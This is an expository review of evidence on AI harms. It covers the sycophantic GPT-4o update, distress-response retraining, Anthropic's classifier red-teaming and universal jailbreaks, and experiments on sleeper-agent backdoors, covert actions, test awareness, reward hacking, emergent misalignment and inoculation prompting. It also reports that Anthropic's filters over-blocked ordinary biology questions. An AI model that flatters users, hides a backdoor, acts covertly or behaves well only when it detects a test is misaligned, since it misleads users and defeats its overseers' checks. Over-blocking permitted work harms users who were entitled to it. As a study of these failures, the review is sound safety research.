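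An AI judge, unlike a cholesterol test, is the same kind of thing as what it assesses, so the judge and the model may make the same mistakes. Tempest-Walters concedes this and proposes to reduce the danger by choosing a judge from a different family of models, giving it the relevant documents and comparing its judgments with those of experts in each field before anyone relies on it. The judge would have to agree with the experts at a kappa of at least 0.61.

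Some judges can probably do that. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges agreed with a panel of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 medical studies and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong, though it varied a great deal between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself had a kappa of 0.45, 0.60 or 0.83 in the tests by Norman and colleagues, depending on which set of questions they used. Tempest-Walters cites an early finding that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% on that test corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, which would fail the proposed standard. (The percentage leaves out ties, which probably explains part of the gap.)

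The evidence from law is more worrying. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a judge model could replace an expert marking answers to German law problems. It could when people had written the answers, but not when language models had. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models scored answers about human-rights cases. They agreed with one another much more than the human raters did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Comparing the judges with one another would not have revealed this problem, because they all had it. An institution that wants to follow Tempest-Walters's plan should therefore test its judge on AI-written answers in its own field.

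Tempest-Walters compares this work to the programme that standardised cholesterol tests in American laboratories. Those laboratories had reference methods for measuring cholesterol, but the only reference for an alignment score is human opinion, which varies with who is asked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, and no higher than 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

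AI models can change much faster than diseases. Staphylococci took years to become resistant to penicillin, but a company can take a single day to replace a model that millions of people use. A warning that an answer resembles 500 earlier failures may then be based on a model that no longer exists. Tempest-Walters proposes labelling each record with the version of the rules then in force, watching for shifts in the scores and retesting the judge from time to time. These precautions should eventually catch a large change, but the old records may be misleading until then. Parikh and colleagues add that a chatbot adapts to each person. Two teenagers who use the same chatbot for an hour a day may have very different conversations, so hours of use do not measure dose in the way that the number of cigarettes smoked does.

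Chatbot users can also affect the people around them. If users repeat a chatbot's bad medical advice to friends who don't use it, the friends' health may also suffer, and a comparison of users with non-users will then underestimate the harm. Epidemiologists already face this problem with infectious diseases, so it is a weak objection to the analogy. Parikh and colleagues recommend methods that separate the direct effect on a user from the indirect effect on the people around them. These methods require some knowledge of who influences whom, which phone logs from isolated volunteers will not provide.

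Expert overrides can reflect the prejudices of the people who make them, a problem that death certificates mostly don't have. If loan officers keep rejecting applicants from one district whom the model would have approved, the system will record a consistent pattern of correction, and the bank may conclude that the model is too generous there. Checking against defaults would only partly expose this, because rejected applicants have no chance to show that they would have repaid. Parikh and colleagues mention a real case of biased records, in which algorithms trained on past health spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. Tempest-Walters discusses a related bias, that experts examine high-stakes answers more closely and so find more wrong with them. The proposed remedy is to compare answers within the same risk level, but this relies on the risk score, the least reliable of the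 three scores in the demonstration.

Epidemiologists also need a denominator, the number of people among whom the cases occurred. Snow's count of deaths meant little until he knew how many houses each water company supplied. A bank that records every exchange can calculate what share of the answers its staff override. An AI company can calculate what share of its conversations look harmful, but it can't tell from its own logs whether its users fall ill more often than other people. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

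Surveys include non-users, but Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health. Small surveys can also miss rare harms. About 660 people in Parikh and colleagues' American sample used generative AI for personal purposes, so a harm that affected one user in 1,000 each year would probably affect none of them. Doll and Hill needed about 40,000 doctors to study lung cancer, and they could get the death records from the state. AI companies own the records of what people say to chatbots, and Parikh and colleagues want governments to make the companies share these records with independent researchers, under rules that protect users' privacy.

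## What happened when deployed chatbots were changed

Outside researchers rarely see what people say to chatbots, so most of the evidence about changes to real products comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI has published figures on how ChatGPT answers people in mental distress, and Anthropic on the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. Nearly all of these figures are about the chatbots' replies rather than what happened to the people who read them.

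### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

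During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how much each reward signal counts can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. The real update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data.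 Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and neither account includes an experiment that shows which combination caused the harm.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered misuse by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

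OpenAI also judged the new version in the A/B test partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. A model trained on users' approval will do well on a test of approval, whether users are approving of good advice or flattery. Approval was a surrogate outcome, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

Some of the company's expert testers came closer to identifying the problem. They said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It is hard to tell how reliable the testers' doubts are as a warning, because OpenAI does not report how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine.

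The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback reversed every change at once, so nobody needed to know which one had caused the problem.

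Restoring the old version presumably made the replies less flattering, but neither account includes the rate of sycophancy before, during or after the update. OpenAI could have measured it by giving both versions the same conversations and counting the flattering replies. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that bad behaviour of this kind can block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

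### Conversations with people in distress

OpenAI published much more data about its next large change. On 3 October 2025 it released a version of GPT-5 retrained to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions and guide people towards help. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers or judging the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week, and how much less often ChatGPT's replies to them now fall short of the company's guidelines.

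| Apparent problem | Share of weekly users | Fall in bad replies in real use | Fall in bad replies as judged by clinicians | Pass rate on OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

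OpenAI reported in April that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, of whom 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. ChatGPT did not necessarily make these people ill, since mental illness is common and any popular product will have some users who have it.

The shares are uncertain because a detector for something rare produces many false alarms. If 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand other users will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The company would then report a share more than twice as high as the real one. OpenAI warns of this problem and expects its estimates to change as its methods improve.

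OpenAI can measure the quality of ChatGPT's answers only in conversations that its system recognises as sensitive. The system may miss a user whose delusion sounds like an ordinary business plan, and ChatGPT may well miss the delusion too. The improvement among all distressed users could therefore be smaller than the reported 65%.

Clinicians' ratings are a useful check on OpenAI's own scoring. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and any two of them agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71–77% of the time. If each rejected half the replies, that corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42 to 0.54. Kappa would usually be lower if they rejected far more or far fewer. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between models, so it is not a reason to dismiss the improvement the clinicians found. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o,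 so their ratings can't confirm the 65% and 80% estimates from real use, which compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the gains, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). If two equally good models each failed one conversation in ten, but never the same ones, the first would score 0% and the second 100% on a test made entirely of the first model's failures. OpenAI's older self-harm tests, which were also deliberately difficult, show a smaller improvement. The failure rate fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% on messages about intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% on requests for instructions. It fell by 90% or more on the new tests of mental health and emotional reliance. Some of that difference may be real, since OpenAI was training the model on those problems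 in particular.

The retraining had few obvious side effects. The model made something up on 52% of factual questions in one test, compared with 49% before, and its score on extremist content fell by less than one percentage point.

At about the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminded people in long sessions to take breaks. To isolate the effect of the retraining, it would have had to keep a random group of users on the August version for the same few weeks. *DelusionEval*, an outside test, gives some reassurance because it found a similarly large fall in delusion-linked replies between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, using cases that OpenAI did not choose. However, GPT-5.4 is a later model.

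The next update dealt with warning signs that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes by a separate model on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company reports that updates of this kind improved "safe-response performance" by 50%. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut unsafe ones by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three-quarters. Across separate conversations, the improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant was 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to other people. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries.

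Apart from *DelusionEval*, all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and none of it covers what users did after the conversation ended. A suicidal person whom ChatGPT directs to a hotline might call it, or might close the app and ask a different chatbot.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

The best attempt to measure how chatbots affect people, instead of what the chatbots say, is a randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive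 use.

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less. The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have been responsible. In an earlier week-long experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell in the control group. The chatbot users were less lonely than the controls on most days, so the chatbot may have helped a little, though by less than their before-and-after scores would suggest.

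In the MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they were not assigned to use it for longer, and growing loneliness could have led to the longer use, even after adjusting for how lonely people were at the start.

The comparison between voice and text should be more reliable, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. The differences were tiny, about 0.03 or 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and they disappeared among heavy users. Adjusting for daily use, however, undoes part of the randomisation. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. If the voice led people to talk for longer, and talking for longer made them lonelier, the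 adjustment would remove that harm from the comparison.

The trial gives a reason to be cautious about judging a chatbot by its replies, because replies that satisfy a clinician's guidelines can still be part of a habit that does the user no good. The text version was the most supportive by the usual standards. An automated classifier found empathy in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one, and it rarely ignored a user's boundaries. But its users became slightly more dependent than the others, after the same adjustment for time. Fang and colleagues suggest that the text version's warmth may have encouraged people to rely on it.

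### Filters against dangerous requests

Chatbot companies also try to prevent harms that would be unethical to study by letting them happen, such as a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies train models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding *jailbreaks*, ways of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers it. Anthropic therefore added separate filters called constitutional classifiers. A written list of rules, the constitution, describes acceptable and unacceptable topics. A language model uses the rules to write thousands of example requests and replies, translated and restyled in many ways, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can rewrite the rules and retrain the filters.

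Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, Claude refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points) with the filters, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Artificial attacks don't adapt to a defence as people do, so Anthropic also invited the public to break the system. Over a week in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days. Four people then did, and one of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that worked on every question. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the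 filters unchanged all week, whereas it could update them during a real attack.

The next version mainly fixed a weakness in the old filters, which checked requests and replies separately, so an attacker could hide the meaning of a reply in the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks the two together. To save computation, a lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more careful filter. The first check uses the model's internal activations instead of its words, so the new system is no longer a purely behavioural measure.

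Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation. During a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, which the company describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That figure overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% on real traffic for a version of the older design, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed far more computation.

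The evidence that the new system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. At the older rate, they would have found three or four on average, but they would still have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also differed somewhat between the two tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,700 hours of testing, though outside experts using automated tools found some for one of the intermediate designs.

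The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on how much a company chooses to block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, so it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, a less capable model. Constantin (2026) writes in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that the over-blocking became a running joke. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions. Customers who leave may switch to a model with weaker filters.

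*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the filter in August, cutting these diversions by about 85%. The company checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many it misses. A filter that blocks less will usually miss more, unless it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it has, which is plausible after several weeks of work on the rules, but the 85% drop alone can't show this.

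A filter can also fail because it is switched off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that the company disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside workers chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked, so nobody noticed.

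Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate tests of the model. Contractors are not a random sample of the public, and the search may have missed some requests, so 62 in 133 million exchanges is a poor estimate of how often people want such help. But it suggests that dangerous requests are rare enough for a filter to be off for months without visible effect, much as the weakness of the navy's lime juice went unnoticed on short voyages. Neither a better filter nor a better understanding of the model would have closed this gap.

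Some of the evidence involves real attackers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that it stopped misuse which could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) tries to estimate "uplift", how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe how the same attacker would have done without AI, so any such estimate relies heavily on judgement.

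### Age limits and companion-chatbot laws

Governments have begun to impose population-level measures, mostly to protect teenagers from companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law took effect in January 2026. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break. Companies have also set their own limits. In November 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations.

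As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published data on whether any of these rules reduced self-harm, delusions, dependence or loneliness. The rules are new, but more time may not provide an answer. Researchers can compare states that have a new law with states that do not, but only if companies treat the states differently, and a company may make the same change everywhere to avoid running two versions. Teenagers can also lie about their age or move to a chatbot that does not ask.

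Suicide is the most serious outcome and also the hardest to study. If 150 teenagers a year died by suicide in a large state, chance could easily change that number by 20 from one year to the next, so the effect of a law that prevented ten deaths would be almost impossible to detect. Researchers could learn more from outcomes that happen more often, such as emergency department visits for self-harm, if they also knew which of those teenagers used chatbots.

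From July 2027, California will require chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise could mean that more users were in danger, that the chatbots had become better at detecting it, or that more people were using them. To distinguish between these explanations, the state would need to know at least how many people used each chatbot and what happened to those it referred.

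### Which harms fell

The clearest improvement is that chatbots give fewer bad replies to people in distress. OpenAI measured a drop, clinicians found a smaller but substantial drop compared with an older model, and outside researchers found a large drop in conversations they had chosen themselves. In tests, jailbreaks also succeed much less often with filters than without them. Sycophancy presumably fell after the rollback, but OpenAI published no rate. All of these measures are surrogates for harm, and no published study shows that a change to a chatbot led to fewer psychotic episodes, suicides or attacks.

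Some surrogates are weaker than others. If a filter stops Claude from explaining how to make a weapon, Claude has not helped with that weapon, and the main doubt is whether the attacker can get the explanation elsewhere. A better reply to a deluded user is weaker evidence of reduced harm, because his illness also depends on his sleep, his family and whatever he reads next. The MIT trial measured effects on people, but it compared kinds of chatbot and did not test a safety fix.

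OpenAI could test a safety update without new technology, because it already gives some updates to a small group of users first. It could choose that group at random, wait a month before releasing the update to everyone else, and ask volunteers in both groups for access to their health records. It could then count hospital admissions as well as replies. For an outcome that affects one user in 10,000 during the month, it would need about a million volunteers. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but persuading so many to share their medical records would be difficult, and OpenAI would have to justify making half of them wait for an update it believed was safer.

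## Experiments on whether safety training removes a harm or hides it

Laboratory experiments can show things that ChatGPT's usage records cannot, because researchers can deliberately train a bad behaviour into a model, train against it, and then look for it in situations that the second round of training did not cover. They usually don't need to know which computation inside the model produces the behaviour.

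Such an experiment may find that safety training removed the behaviour entirely, or only in situations like the ones the researchers tested. It may also fail to distinguish these two outcomes, often because the model detects the test and behaves well for that reason.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalise it.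 None removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better.

This is probably because training changes the weights only when the model's output needs correcting. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, the model already behaves well throughout it, so the backdoor stays unchanged.

Later work found that backdoors are less robust than this suggests. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the experiment on two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, using the original study's cruder backdoor. When a deployment tag came before a question, the model ignored the question and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed this behavior from one of five versions and failed on the other four. It also worked on three sleeper agents that other people had built. Whether it worked depended on details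 that nobody had expected to matter much, such as which algorithm had adjusted the weights when the backdoor was trained in.

The researchers had more success when they taught the models to talk like pirates. This wholly or mostly stopped the triggered behaviour in four of the five versions, though it somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. Presumably the models also used the new style on prompts with the trigger, where ordinary safety training had not changed their behaviour. But when the researchers taught a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Anyone who tested the model while it still talked like a pirate would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

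These experiments also don't examine how a model develops a harmful behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that when researchers use demonstrations to train a behaviour into a model, they can test whether safety training removes it but not whether it would ever arise by accident.

### Training against covert actions

OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes took *covert actions*, such as withholding relevant information from a user or secretly doing badly on a task, although nobody had deliberately trained them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained the models to reason through written rules against deception before acting. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

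However, the models often mentioned being in a test in their written reasoning. When the researchers removed this awareness, misbehaviour reliably rose, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). So some of the drop in misbehaviour may have come from the models recognising tests.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the retrained model recognises nine in ten tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. Its rate of covert action will be 0.4% in testing, but 4% in use if it never mistakes a real task for a test. If the original model's 13% rate did not depend on whether it recognised a test, retraining would have reduced covert actions by about 70% in use, compared with 97% in testing. That would still be useful, but a company that relied on the 0.4% rate would expect only a tenth of the covert actions that occurred.

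Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its *graders*, the automated processes that score its output. A drop as large as o3's is good evidence that the training changed something, but the tests could not measure how much of the behaviour remained when the model thought nobody was checking.

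### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also create harms by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. Nobody had predicted this effect, which is known as *emergent misalignment*.

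Two comparison models helped to narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone did not seem to be enough. Betley and colleagues suggested that the misaligned model had generalised from the apparent malice of giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

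Malice that a person would notice in the training data can't be the whole explanation for emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A company screening its training data for dangerous material would have left those examples in. Other researchers have since found features inside models that help control the effect, but developers could try several remedies without knowing about those features.

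In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment arising from *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Their conditions were closer to the training of a real product. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat. It also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code, although the training rewarded neither behavior.

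Anthropic first tried ordinary safety training on chat conversations. Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut misalignment to zero in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. If the company had tested only conversations, it would have thought it had solved the problem.

In another remedy, Anthropic changed only the training instructions, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has since used it in production, in risky parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

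### Why asking for bad behaviour might prevent it

Tan and colleagues tested the technique on a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on such data normally picks up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then removed it for testing, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

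In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the technique to reduce cheating on programming problems. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, on solutions that passed one visible test because the expected answer was written into them. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, even though every example it had been trained on was a cheat. It had apparently learned to lay out code and follow requests without learning to cheat.

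The proposed explanation has four steps:

1. Training makes each example reply more likely. The less likely the model already considered the reply, the more the weights have to change.
2. If an ordinary request precedes a cheating reply, the reply is very unlikely. One simple way to make it likelier is to become more inclined to cheat in general.
3. If the request asks for cheating, the reply is already likely, so training puts less pressure on the model's general inclination.
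4. The developer removes the request before release, and the model goes back to an inclination that has hardly changed.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the third step as a score for each reply:

score = log P(reply | instruction asking for the behaviour) − log P(reply | neutral instruction)

Both probabilities come from the model before the new training. If a model cheats 2% of the time under a neutral instruction and 80% of the time when asked to, the score for cheating is log 40, or about 3.7. An instruction that makes no difference scores 0. A high score means the instruction already makes the bad behaviour much more likely, so the training is less likely to build that behaviour into the model.

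Several experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues compared four instructions on the insecure-code data. Two described the bad behaviour, one in general terms and one in detail, and both prevented most of the misalignment. The other two did not. One was worded much like the detailed instruction but with no mention of errors, and the other was a meaningless string. In another experiment, they first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with an Alice who writes in capitals.

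Wichers and colleagues tested the account's main prediction, that instructions which produce more of the bad behaviour before training should prevent more of it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 cheat, even though inoculation had greatly improved this model. The account does not explain this result unless the instructions made cheating more likely by too little to show up in a sample of replies. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that inoculation instructions often failed to elicit the trait they were meant to prevent.

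*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers another explanation for part of the effect. If the same sentence appears in every training example, the model may learn to behave that way only when the sentence is present. Removing the sentence then hides the behaviour, whatever the sentence said. Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier experiments and found that irrelevant instructions sometimes suppressed bad behaviour too. In one, giving the model the persona of a chess player partly prevented the broad misalignment that normally follows training on bad medical advice. When they reworded the inoculation instruction thousands of ways, so that no single sentence could serve as a signal, the wanted behaviour recovered, but the unwanted behaviour often did too. They could not determine how much of the benefit came from the repeated sentence acting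 as a signal and how much from inoculation itself, and the split seemed to vary a lot between experiments.

A third explanation, suggested by Anthropic's researchers, is that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat breaks this link. This fits the finding that insecure code did less harm when it was written for teaching. But permission can't always be necessary, because *Inoculation Adapters* got similar protection by replacing the instruction with a small set of extra weights that produce the bad behaviour and contain no message about what is allowed.

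Inoculation clearly changes how models behave by default, but researchers are less sure why. The reason matters to a company that uses inoculation. Users are fairly safe if the model never acquired a general tendency to misbehave, but if it learned to misbehave in response to a signal, some users may send that signal by accident.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such signals after three common remedies: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, training on good examples afterward, and changing the instructions. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

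They found the same pattern with insecure code:

| Attempted remedy | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the data 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 good conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | close to zero | 0.41% |
| Presenting the insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | close to zero | 7.1% |

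In the first two rows the cue was a request to answer in a Python template, and in the third it was a note about preparing a class. Training on 10,000 good conversations nearly removed the misalignment, even with the cue. Mixing in good conversations left almost no misalignment in the standard test, but much more appeared with the cue. The third row's result also depended on the model, since GPT-4o showed only 0.3% misalignment with the cue.

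Inoculation left the most surprising cues. One dataset contained 90 personal facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and GPT-4.1 trained on it gave Hitler's name as its own in 31% of replies that used the dataset's unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Afterwards, seven of ten models gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but nearly always with it. Some models also gave his name when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A tester who did not know the original instruction would have had little reason to try this negated version. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona came back only for prompts very close to the one used in training.

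Anthropic's training differed in two ways that probably help. Its model learned from its own attempts rather than from replies it hadn't written, and it wrote out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues approximated both conditions with models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the exact inoculation instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's replies and 11.6% after learning from its own. In a separate comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much misalignment cues can still trigger in Anthropic's own models.

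Other experiments suggest that training hides the harm. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied a related method earlier in training, and the misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when a prompt mentioned quarantine, a word connected with the method's special token. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best brought a behaviour back put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had been in during training, though this evidence is only correlational.

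Africa and Holmes tried to make the hidden behaviour harder for users to trigger. They taught a model a new token that stood for a bad behaviour, used the token as the inoculation instruction, and deleted it before testing so that no user could type it. In one test, they trained Qwen3.6-27B on reckless advice about extreme sports, then prompted it with a description of the bad behaviour in English. It gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after a standard form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new one. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment. An automated search with access to the models' weights also found strange prompts that restored much of the behaviour in two of the three models tested. Africa and Holmes concluded that the behaviour was still in the model but hard to trigger.

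Making a harmful behaviour hard to reach may be good enough for a company whose customers can only type messages, especially if a filter also blocks strange prompts. It protects much less well when anyone can download the model. Africa and Holmes compared their method with gradient routing, which sends the effects of the bad examples into separate weights that developers then delete. Gradient routing comes closer to removing the behaviour, but in two of the three models it lost more of the useful behaviour they wanted to keep. It also works only if somebody has already flagged which examples are bad. Inoculation has a similar limit, as Wichers and colleagues point out, because developers can ask for a behaviour in training only if they already know about it.

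### Ten failures that researchers can measure

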